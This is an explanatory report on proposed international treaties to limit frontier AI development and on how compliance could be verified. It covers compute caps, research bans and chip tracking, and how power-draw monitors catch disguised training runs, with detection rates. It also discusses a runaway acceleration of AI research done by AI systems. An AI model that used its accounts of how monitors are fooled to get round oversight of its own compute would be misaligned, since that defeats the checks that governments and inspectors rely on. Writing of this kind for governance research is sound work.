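A research ban would restrict what people may investigate and publish, which a limit on large training runs mostly does not. American law has precedents for such restrictions. It classifies nuclear weapons designs as secret from the moment somebody thinks of them, and it lets the government block the publication of patent applications that threaten national security. The failed American attempt to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm is a closer precedent, because nuclear weapons design began as a government secret, while AI researchers are used to publishing papers and code. In *Junger v. Daley*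 (2000), a US appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code, so a broad ban on publishing AI methods would face a serious challenge in American courts.

Some of the mechanisms Scher lists, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, sting operations and lie detectors, are intrusive even by the standards of secret government work. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening. Scher warns that governments could misuse these mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. An authoritarian government might welcome a treaty that required it to watch its scientists. Informants and journalists can also expose a secret project more easily in an open society than in a closed one, so American negotiators could reasonably object that their own side would be easier to check.

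The hardest problem is defining what the ban covers. Inspectors can count a computer's operations but have no similar way to measure ideas, so Goertzel and Pitt's hedge fund programmer would be difficult for this kind of rule to handle. Epoch AI thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better training data, so the ban might also have to cover cleaning up a dataset, which seems unreasonable to treat as a crime.

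Safety research can also raise capability. Training models on people's judgements of their answers began partly as a way to make AI do what its users want, and it helped turn language models into successful products. A research ban would have a gap if it allowed such work, but forbidding the work would make AI harder to control.

A treaty could partly solve this problem by following the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines a list of named chemicals with a general ban. It would name certain methods and also forbid any other work intended to advance frontier capabilities. Researchers would at least know that most of their work was legal. However, inspectors would have to judge intentions for any method not on the list, and anyone could learn from the list which methods work.

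### AI that does AI research

All of this assumes that people do the research, but AI systems are doing a growing share of it. Companies already report that their own models speed up their work. If AI could do all the research, a programme would need only chips and a suitable model. It would also have far fewer people who might defect, talk to an inspector or quit because the work is illegal.

An AI that does research might not need many chips to think up ideas. By the estimate in the previous section, a thousand copies of GLM-5.2 can run on about 72 H100s, or nine servers. A model good enough to replace frontier researchers may well be larger, and its experiments would need chips too. Even so, researchers would no longer be few or easy to count.

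It is uncertain whether such research would accelerate by itself. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a developer whose chips and human staff stay fixed. AI progress feeds back into research because more capable models can do a larger share of the tasks and more efficient ones do more work per chip. For progress to keep accelerating, each effect must more than offset the extra research effort that the next improvement requires. On Tadepalli's scale, any value above 1 is enough. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability but only 1.07 for efficiency.

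Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since the data are too noisy and come from past AI development. The model also omits the compute needed for experiments, which the findings of Gundlach and colleagues suggest could be a serious constraint. Epoch AI thinks compute will probably prevent a runaway acceleration but does not rule one out. Even a temporary acceleration would be a problem for a treaty, because r would rise while the limit was in force.

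Automating research has one advantage for inspectors, which is that recording everything an AI system does raises fewer legal and moral objections than recording everything a scientist does. Software on monitored chips could look for signs that a model was working on forbidden research. The method fails on chips that nobody monitors, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge.

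Scher also suggests preventing such models from existing. A treaty could, for example, limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Developers would dislike this rule, since programming is among the most valuable things their models do. No one can yet prove that a model lacks an ability rather than just failing to show it in a test. The draft treaty of 2025 aimed to stop development before AI could automate research. Each further step towards automation makes the treaty's research restrictions less useful, regardless of how they limit human scientists.

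### Lowering the limit instead

Instead of restricting research, a treaty could lower the compute limit every year. This would avoid most of the objections above, because inspectors would still count operations and nobody would have to define which ideas are forbidden. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change its thresholds after it takes effect. The limit would have to fall as fast as algorithms improve, and the parties would have to agree on that rate, which experts put anywhere from 2-fold to 50-fold a year. A state that wanted to train larger models would have an incentive to argue for a low estimate.

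Lowering the limit also doesn't affect models that developers trained legally under the old one. So regulators have to lower it before a dangerous capability becomes affordable, when there is least evidence of the danger.

The limit can be lowered only so far. A tenfold cut makes up for 2.1 years of progress if r is 3, and for one year if r is 10. After two such cuts, a limit of 10²⁴ becomes 10²², which one server with eight H100s can reach in 36 days. After three it is 10²¹, which takes the same server less than four days. Mueller's objection would apply at that level, because the treaty would cover a great deal of ordinary university research. Barnett points out that limits on compute eventually stop working, once a single consumer graphics chip is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

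Three cuts would therefore last about six years at r = 3, or three years at r = 10. If a research ban reduced effort to a tenth and progress was proportional to the square root of effort, the same cuts would last about 20 years at r = 3, or 10 years at r = 10. A treaty meant to last for decades would need both the cuts and the ban, and the ban would have to take effect while people still did most of the research.

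## What the draft treaties would limit

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, the most detailed of the treaty texts on superintelligence, contains a compute limit and a research ban. Other designs would test the most powerful models, slow their development, or have several governments build them together. The choice between these designs depends partly on how dangerous superintelligence is and on what rival governments might sign.

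### A ban on large training runs

The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test a model for that ability, so the working rules limit the number of computing operations a run can use. Any unauthorised run above the limits is treated as an attempt to build superintelligence.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
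| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval, monitoring, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

For a training run in the middle range, the developer must submit its code, its training data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the treaty's technical body can order a pause later. Requiring both approvals gives each government a check on the other, but also lets either one hold up a commercial competitor's work.

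The draft's limit on post-training, which is further training of a finished model, is lower than its main limit because many models above the main limit already exist. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 such models, and anyone could download the weights of many of them. A treaty cannot recall the downloaded copies, so the draft restricts how much people can build on them by counting all further training of a pre-treaty model as post-training.

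The main limit is below the computation used to train some existing models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. Companies could keep running such models but could not train new ones of that size. Scher and colleagues compare this to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below what its members already had and made them scrap dozens of large warships. The comparison is imperfect because companies would not have to scrap their existing models.

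### Why the limit on chips is 16

The draft would also require any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be registered and kept in a declared facility within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. Owners would keep their chips, though someone with a small cluster might have to move it to a larger data centre and use it remotely.

The number 16 follows from the limits on training. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, 16 H100s manage 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. The times they need are

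10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or about 18 days,

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or about five years.

The owner of an unregistered cluster could therefore reach the level where monitoring starts, but would need about five years to reach the prohibited level. Scher and colleagues calculate 7.3 days for the monitoring level and two years for the prohibited level, because they assume that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic. Even on the slower assumption, 16 chips reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in about six months, so the register protects that limit much less than the main one.

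Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which is more than hobbyists spend. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory has. A higher threshold would be easier to enforce, since Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. But it would let unregistered owners reach the prohibited level sooner.

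If better algorithms reduce the compute needed by two-thirds each year, then after two years 16 chips could do in under seven months what takes them five years now. This is one reason the draft also restricts research, including work on more efficient chips, and allows the chip limit to be lowered later, for example to eight H100s.

### Who decides, and when the limits end

An Executive Council would govern the treaty. At first its members would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds. In an emergency its director could change them at once, but the changes would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved them.

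This arrangement reflects where the chips and the leading developers are, and two governments can decide faster than a hundred. However, the limit is hard to lower because the decision must be unanimous. If the United States and China could not agree on how fast algorithms were improving, the old limit would stay in place and become less effective.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole draft at once. In the first stage that MIRI describes, the two countries would promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, and each would start to track its own chips. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would then agree on limits and run joint trials of inspection, and other countries would join after that. The incident channel that the two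 governments agreed on in September 2026 resembles a second-stage step, but the public results of their summits don't include the chip tracking from the first stage.

The draft has no end date. Its limits might last for decades, until researchers have had several years of success in alignment, the work of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. Scher and colleagues also suggest waiting for expert agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and for strong controls on misuse. Governments could add their own conditions, for example on unemployment. Both council members would have to agree to lift the limits, so a country that expected to lose the resumed race could keep them in force.

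A party would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the other parties could act to prevent it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. A great power seems unlikely to cooperate with this, but the notice would at least give the others time to respond.

### A lower cap, or a test instead of a cap

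In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a simpler treaty with a single worldwide cap on training compute. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the cap was 10²¹ FLOP, and the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Training GPT-2 took about that much compute, and one H100 can do it in a month, so Mueller's objection that AI rules end up governing computing in general would apply from the first day. But the lower cap would last longer. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP would need more than six years to fall to 10²¹.

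Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their main thresholds at 10²³, 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP. If Miotti and Wasil's threshold is included, the highest is 10,000 times the lowest. The thresholds differ partly because some trigger oversight and others a ban, and partly because evidence is lacking about where the danger begins.

Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty, which would not ban any model in advance because of its size. Public AI safety institutes would examine each model above a threshold at intervals during its development. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would have to report how much compute their customers used. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models.

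This design is less restrictive than a ban, because a large model that turned out to be safe could go ahead. But it depends on tests that can show whether a model is safe, and Scholefield and colleagues report that the UK's institute said such evaluations could not yet certify this. The developer might instead have to present a "safety case", a structured argument that the risks are below a set level. The developer would then bear the burden of proof, but someone would still have to judge the argument.

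Rivalry between states makes it harder to judge whether a model is safe. Examining a model thoroughly requires access to its weights and a security clearance, so an institute may be able to do it only for models from its own country. American officials would then have to rely on a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa. Under the MIRI draft, the two sides would instead have to agree on a count of operations, which leaves less room for judgement.

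### Plan A: a slowdown with a date

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published its Plan A in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The plan is a year-by-year story of a deal between the United States and China. The group's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the story, the deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes how the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centres that both can audit. From the early 2030s, companies would train better models under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when models are about as able as the most brilliant people. For some years, very large numbers of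 these models would work on alignment under close guard. Development would resume around 2040 if the results were good enough.

The main disagreement with the MIRI draft is about how long a treaty can last. Astral Codex Ten points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. If agreements tend to break down, governments should get what they need from this one within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues, replying to the general argument for a short pause, say that alignment may be very difficult and five years might not be enough. Both points may be right, and then neither treaty would last long enough.

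Plan A's deadline also comes from an estimate about hidden chips. The AI Futures Project thinks that governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. China has roughly a tenth of the world's 44 million H100-equivalents. If it hid 1.5% of its share, the secret project would have about 66,000, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about six weeks. The estimate of more than a decade therefore holds only if superintelligence takes far more than a few runs of that size, or if a secret project could not match the research of the open ones.

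The MIRI draft forbids people to publish methods that would advance general AI, while Plan A requires companies to make their methods public. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the benefit of openness: "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". But a hidden project could also learn from the published methods.

### A joint project to build AGI

Governments could also try to end the race by building AGI together. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes one version and warns that many of its details are surely wrong. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and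 Germany, which are essential to the chip industry.

Members would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, with training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as would otherwise happen. They would need the project's permission for any outside run above 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest known runs used about half that, so the rule would stop very little current work. It is meant to give the project a large enough lead that it can slow down at dangerous moments.

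The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could settle most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The other eight founders would together hold 15%, just enough to reach two thirds of the votes when combined with the US share.

These safeguards are weaker than they look. Companies could buy up to 23% of the shares, but without votes. If they bought the full 23% and only the remaining shares counted in votes, the United States would have 52 votes out of 77, slightly more than two thirds. Only the requirement for the founders' separate consent would then restrain it, and the draft treaty text in the appendix omits that requirement. The founders would have some physical protection, since each could shut down the project's data centres and several would have to act together to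 unlock the model weights.

A related proposal leaves out both superpowers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of mid-sized "bridge powers" could protect their sovereignty by building frontier models together. This might give those countries more influence over a later treaty, but until then it would add another competitor to the race.

### Why rivals might join

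Premise R3 is that rival states will not accept the same limits. The MIRI draft and Plan A respond by starting with the United States and China, because if those two agreed, they would have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger is shared, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade both governments. They concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025.

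Plan A also argues that China would want a deal because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, doubts that Beijing sees it that way, since China leads in batteries, drones, robots and electricity and may expect to close an eight-month gap in AI. A Plan A co-author replied in the discussion that the side falling behind has more reason to want a deal. This is true, but it also gives the side ahead less reason to want one. The side behind would prefer an enforced tie to a freeze that keeps the gap, while the leader would prefer the freeze. An enforced tie can attract both only if both think the risk of racing is high.

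Access to chips is the main incentive for everyone else. Under the MIRI draft, members could own AI chips in monitored facilities, while outsiders normally could not buy the chips or the machines that make them. Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries with certified rules for frontier AI could import advanced chips. Because so few countries can make these chips, this would put strong pressure on most of the world, but much less on China, which is building its own supply. Denying chips is therefore a better answer to R4, the problem of states left outside, than to R3.

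Trade could work in a similar way. Scholefield and colleagues cite research that found treaties are more effective when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. They consider trade and sharing AI's benefits the most promising incentives. They also describe a proposal for members to restrict trade in AI products with countries that lack certified rules.

The joint project relies on shared ownership. Even a country that stayed out would receive part of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI against its sovereignty, if it stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP and did not attack members. China could buy shares but would not be a founder, and it would have to trust an organisation in which its rival held most of the votes and controlled the most powerful technology ever built. As in the payoff example, the prospect of staying second would make China readier to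 race. Forethought acknowledges that its design is less likely to include China than a UN-led project, and that this could lead to racing or conflict. The project would reduce rivalry among allies, but critics of AI treaties mostly worry about rivalry with China.

Taiwan is a problem for all these plans because it makes most of the advanced chips and China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group in the hope that China will join.

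### Objections to the designs

Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up useful AI, create some openings for authoritarian rule, end the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They accept this because they think racing is more dangerous.

Critics who expect great benefits from AI object most to losing those benefits. The draft allows existing models and specialised AI for fields such as drug discovery. But much recent progress has come from general models, and the loss would grow each year the ban lasted. Supporters of Plan A claim it would avoid most of this loss. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor. In the plan's scenario, economies grow by double-digit and even triple-digit percentages a year during the slowdown. The plan's own supporters made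 this forecast, and no large economy has ever grown at triple-digit rates. Delay also carries a safety risk, since advanced AI might help to prevent pandemics or wars. Astral Codex Ten concludes from this that a slowdown should last for decades at most.

The second worry is concentrated power. A body that decides who may train AI could help a government watch its citizens or suppress competitors. Plan A raises this worry most, because auditors could see what people ask AI systems to do. The critical essay reports that the plan would cap unrecorded consumer use at 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide. By the earlier estimate, that could run about two million copies of GLM-5.2 at once, for a world population of eight billion. Plan A's author replied that the plan would still work with far more private use and without its ban on advanced open-weight models. Another participant doubted that governments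 would choose the more private version.

Scher and colleagues answer that the race would concentrate power more than the treaty would, because a group of one to ten people might be the first to control a superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is close and somebody can control it. If it is far away, the treaty would create new powers to prevent a danger that does not yet exist.

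Plan A has also drawn criticism for having no procedure to settle disputes. In one episode, American and Chinese regulators disagree about a new training method, and their presidents threaten and shout at each other until they reach a deal. The critical essay objects that treaties exist to replace such contests with rules, and that no government would put its economy at a rival's mercy without such rules. The plan's author replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, would welcome a better procedure, and still thought the plan was better than no deal. The MIRI draft does have a procedure, but it would deadlock whenever the two members disagreed.

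American officials would probably object most to losing their lead. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the Plan A deal and China has 8%. By 2040 the shares are 35% and 20%, and China also has the published algorithms. If the deal then broke down, China would be in a much stronger position than if there had been no deal. The article still concludes that Plan A reduces the danger from uncontrolled AI by more than it increases this risk. The MIRI draft would stop frontier training rather than even out the hardware, but it would also remove most of the value of the American lead. Scher and colleagues think that lead is only about six months, so the United States would be giving up less than it may believe.

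Another objection in the same article is that Plan A holds back software but lets compute grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes runaway AI research about five times as fast. The four tenfold increases by 2040 would make it about 600 times as fast, so an acceleration that would once have taken a year could be over in a day. The plan relies on each side's ability to destroy the other's data centres if runaway research begins.

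The article suggests freezing hardware first and letting algorithms advance slowly. Governments could add chips later if that proved safer, but they would find it very hard to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on. The disadvantage is that algorithms, unlike hardware, leak to secret projects. The MIRI draft comes closer to the article's advice, since its council could limit how many chips the world makes each year.

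States that stay out threaten every plan. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up within a couple of years. They expect governments that understand the risk to join, and would sanction those that refused. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks Plan A assumes this problem won't arise. The plan would place American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, and in his view it treats both countries as convenient territory rather than as governments that might refuse. The criticism is fair, but a country that can't make or buy advanced chips has little chance of reaching the frontier alone. For some years, the countries that could defeat a treaty by staying out will mostly be those in the chip supply chain.

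The MIRI draft may also come too late, because it assumes that existing models can't do much to advance AI research and that inspectors therefore need to watch training more than use. This was reasonable in August 2025. By late 2026, companies report that their models speed up their own research, and the draft would leave those models running. Scher and colleagues foresaw this and warned that a later treaty would also have to control what models do, which is more intrusive and harder to check.

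### The five designs compared

| Design | What it limits | Who joins first | Who decides | What is still allowed | Answer to rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, post-training above 10²³, unregistered clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, some research | United States and China | Both governments, unanimously | Existing models, small runs, approved medium runs, specialised AI | Two founders; no chips for outsiders |
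| Global compute cap | Training above 10²¹ FLOP | States in general | The parties, with a review at least once a year | Smaller runs | The same cap for everyone |
| Conditional treaty | Models above a threshold that pose unacceptable risk | A group that includes the United States and China | AI safety institutes | Any model that passes | Fewer restrictions; trade and shared benefits |
| Plan A | Capability, under a rising ceiling with a pause from about 2035 to 2040 | United States and China | Bargaining between governments | Commercial training below the ceiling, growth in compute | An enforced tie; shared benefits for others |
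| Joint AGI project | Outside runs above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission | United States and eight allies | Weighted votes, 52% of them American | The project's own AGI and superintelligence | Shared ownership; no AI trade with countries that break the rules |

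## How compliance could be checked

These designs would restrain a rival only if other governments could check that it was complying, and premise S3 is that inspectors cannot do this for software. Most proposals would have inspectors monitor chips instead. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips from the factory to relying on finding secret data centres later. Inspectors would count the chips that factories make and sell, match them to the data centres that a state has declared, check what the chips there are doing, and search for undeclared data centres.

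### Counting the chips

A chip register would resemble the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep. Each advanced chip would receive a unique identity at the factory, and its owners would report every sale, move and disposal. From these reports, factory records and customs data, inspectors would calculate

missing chips = chips made − chips at declared sites − chips in transit or storage − chips destroyed.

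Missing chips matter more when a treaty sets a lower cap on computation. Suppose factories make 1,000,000 chips, and inspectors can place 960,000 at declared sites, 25,000 in transit or storage and 12,000 in scrap, leaving 3,000 missing. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 3,000 H100s would need more than two and a half years to perform 10²⁶ operations, but only about ten days to perform 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft.

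Ansari considers a register achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation in 2023. Chips are harder to follow after their first sale. Nvidia sells some directly to their users and others through server makers, a few large distributors and many small resellers, as Avellar and Grunewald (2026) explain in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. American export records give the total of past shipments but don't show how many chips a site holds today, so a register would need regular reports from owners.

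A chip register would also need to include the chips already in use. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites Epoch AI data that traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies owning them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If each matched an H100, those chips could together perform 10²⁶ operations in about three days. States would have to declare their existing chips when they joined a treaty, and the register would not show any chips that nobody had entered.

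### Matching chips to declared sites

Inspectors can compare a random sample of the serial numbers registered for a site with the machines in the racks. Avellar and Grunewald rate such visits as highly effective but intrusive and expensive. Inspectors must also test that the machines are genuine and working. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, in a scheme that allegedly included deceiving inspectors.

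Site visits could begin at once because they need no new technology. The racks in a data centre look much the same whatever the chips are calculating, so inspectors would learn far more if they could also question staff and read records. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside laboratory staff would make an unapproved training run about as hard to hide as a plane taking off in view of air-traffic control. That comparison is too generous, because air-traffic controllers can see the runway.

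Paying for inspections would probably be easier than getting permission for them. Twenty inspectors at each of 1,000 large sites would be 20,000 people. If each cost $200,000 a year, the annual total would be $4 billion, less than the estimated cost of the Horinger campus alone. Existing agencies are much smaller. The Trump administration requested $450 million for all of BIS, the American export control bureau, for 2027. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest that accredited private auditors do some of the checking.

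Between visits, signal delays can help show where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, using a secret key stored inside it, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of the server. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in mainland China. A slow reply is only weak evidence that the chip is far away, because ordinary network delays could explain it.

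Ansari reports an estimate that a system of several dozen servers for locating chips would cost less than $1 million over several years. It would work only for chips that are switched on, and only as long as its cryptographic keys stayed secret. Like a site visit, it would show where a chip is but not what the chip is doing.

### Recognising training from power and network data

So far, governments mostly rely on companies to report their own computing. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on possible methods, concludes that such reports do not replace outside checks. Cloud companies already keep records that could support those checks, including how many chips each customer uses, for how long, and how the chips are connected.

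Software can also detect training from a job's power use, network traffic and chip activity. These follow a recognisable pattern because the chips alternate between making predictions and correcting the model's weights, whereas a finished model only makes predictions. Ansari reports 95% accuracy at identifying training across ten types of model when the cloud provider cooperates, but noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested the method against deliberate deception.

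In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software used these to distinguish between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then disguised training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after showing it only the other three. It detected at least 99% of training under three of the disguises. Under the hardest, it detected 48–88%, depending on the model, but adding a further rule raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%, so a cheat would need more chips or more time.

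An earlier study by Rahman and Tajdari reportedly relied on readings from the chip's own sensors and detected only 43% of training in its hardest case. The site's operator controls the software that reports those readings. An outside probe doesn't depend on that software, but somebody has to install and guard the probe.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the permitted work, also on one H200, and had software flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The software flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a continuous test it caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. The approach depends on the permitted work being recorded completely and honestly. If it isn't, the monitor can miss training.

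There was one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most isolated alarms, since a large training run would affect many chips at once. However, neither study tested a whole cluster.

Even perfect classification would show only that the chips are training a model, not which model, how large the training run will be, or whether the treaty permits it.

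A treaty could also limit what a group of chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the data that can pass in and out of small groups, for example 128 chips with fast links inside the group and slow links to everything else. Such a group could still run a finished model for many users. Working alone, 128 H100s would need about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, although they could reach 10²⁴ in less than eight months. Inspectors could enforce the restriction without seeing any code. The restriction will become less effective as developers find ways to train with less communication.

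### Adding up the computation

A cap on FLOP requires inspectors to establish a total. They can start with everything that a site could have done and subtract the work that they have confirmed:

unexplained FLOP = chips × time × speed − confirmed FLOP.

Ten thousand H100s running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If inspectors can confirm what the chips did for 6.9 million of those hours, the unverified 300,000 are enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations. That would be negligible under a cap of 10²⁶ operations, but three such months would exceed a cap of 10²⁴.

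Electricity use provides a check on this sum because every operation uses energy. But the amount varies with the kind of arithmetic and how the chip is running, so one meter reading is consistent with many totals. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this uncertainty on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. With extra conditions, including the right to repeat the declared work and measure its energy use, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

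At 5.9%, the operator of a site with 100,000 H100s could hide the work of about 5,900, which would need some 16 months to perform 10²⁶ operations. These figures are rough because the measurements come from older chips. They are consistent with the better results from the current probes, because those tests used the pattern of the current, either to recognise training or to flag anything unlike the permitted work, whereas Kimpson and colleagues asked how much computation the total energy could have powered.

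### Re-running part of a training run

Inspectors could repeat some of the declared work to confirm it. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that software on the chips save copies of the weights at intervals during training. As Ansari describes the scheme, the chip would also compute a short fingerprint of each copy, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters the file. Inspectors would receive the hashes during training, so the developer could not rewrite the record afterwards.

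Inspectors would choose a segment of the training run, start from the weights saved at its beginning, feed in the same data and see whether they arrived at the next saved weights. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has misreported 200 of them. Ten segments chosen at random would include at least one misreported segment about 89% of the time, and checking them would take only 1% of the original compute. If only 50 segments were misreported, the chance would fall to 40%, so inspectors would need a larger sample.

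The two results will seldom match exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. *OVIG* (2026) presents a method for setting the permitted difference by experiment. If the permitted difference is too small, honest developers will fail the check, but the larger it is, the less a pass proves.

A successful re-run confirms that the developer did the declared work but does not show that its chips did nothing else. Shavit's plan therefore includes checking the logs of a random sample of chips. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses 32,000 of the world's 44 million H100-equivalents. If each H100-equivalent were one chip, a random sample of about 4,100 would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP of the same length would use only 320 chips, so the sample would have to be about a hundred times as large to have the same chance. The calculation assumes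 that every chip is on the register and that its log is accurate.

Ansari describes Shavit's method as still at the research stage and quotes Shavit's view that secure and efficient versions have yet to be developed.

### Meters and guarantee processors

A chip could also count its own operations. H100s already have counters for this, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, not to withstand a hostile owner. Ansari considers them the weakest option for a treaty, though they may be good enough for domestic regulation of cooperative companies.

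A stronger design would build thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would stop when the allowance ran out unless an authority renewed it. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would take up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. That is a small share of the chip, but Ansari doubts that blocks so small could include enough protection against a determined attacker.

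The other main design puts a separate "guarantee processor" beside the AI chip, inside a sealed case. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through this processor, which can count operations, save fingerprints of the weights and check whether the work follows an agreed rule. Opening the case erases the device's secret keys and may disable the chip permanently. The designers have not established how much the added processor would slow the chip.

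No seal will stop a government with a specialised laboratory from opening a few chips. Ansari argues that a treaty could still work, because opening thousands of chips would be slow and expensive, and seals could be designed to leave evidence of any attempt. A secret change at the factory is more worrying because it could affect every chip in a production run.

Governments may also object to a device that can switch off their computers, because whoever controls the renewals would have power over much of a country's economy. One proposal would require several governments to approve a shutdown, but nobody has worked out the details. A meter that only reports its measurements would be easier for governments to accept.

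None of these methods has to work perfectly if inspectors combine them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If three independent checks each detected half of all violations, together they would detect 87.5%, and six would detect about 98%. Real checks would not be fully independent, because a government that cheats can try to defeat all of them at once.

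### Searching for undeclared sites

To find chips that inspectors don't know about, governments can use satellite pictures, infrared images that show heat, electricity records and informants. Inspectors then have to visit the suspicious buildings these sources identify or investigate them further.

Large sites stand out because of their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that. Ten megawatts supports roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. They conclude that sites of that size are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. A state that tries to hide a site might conceal even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think this would be difficult.

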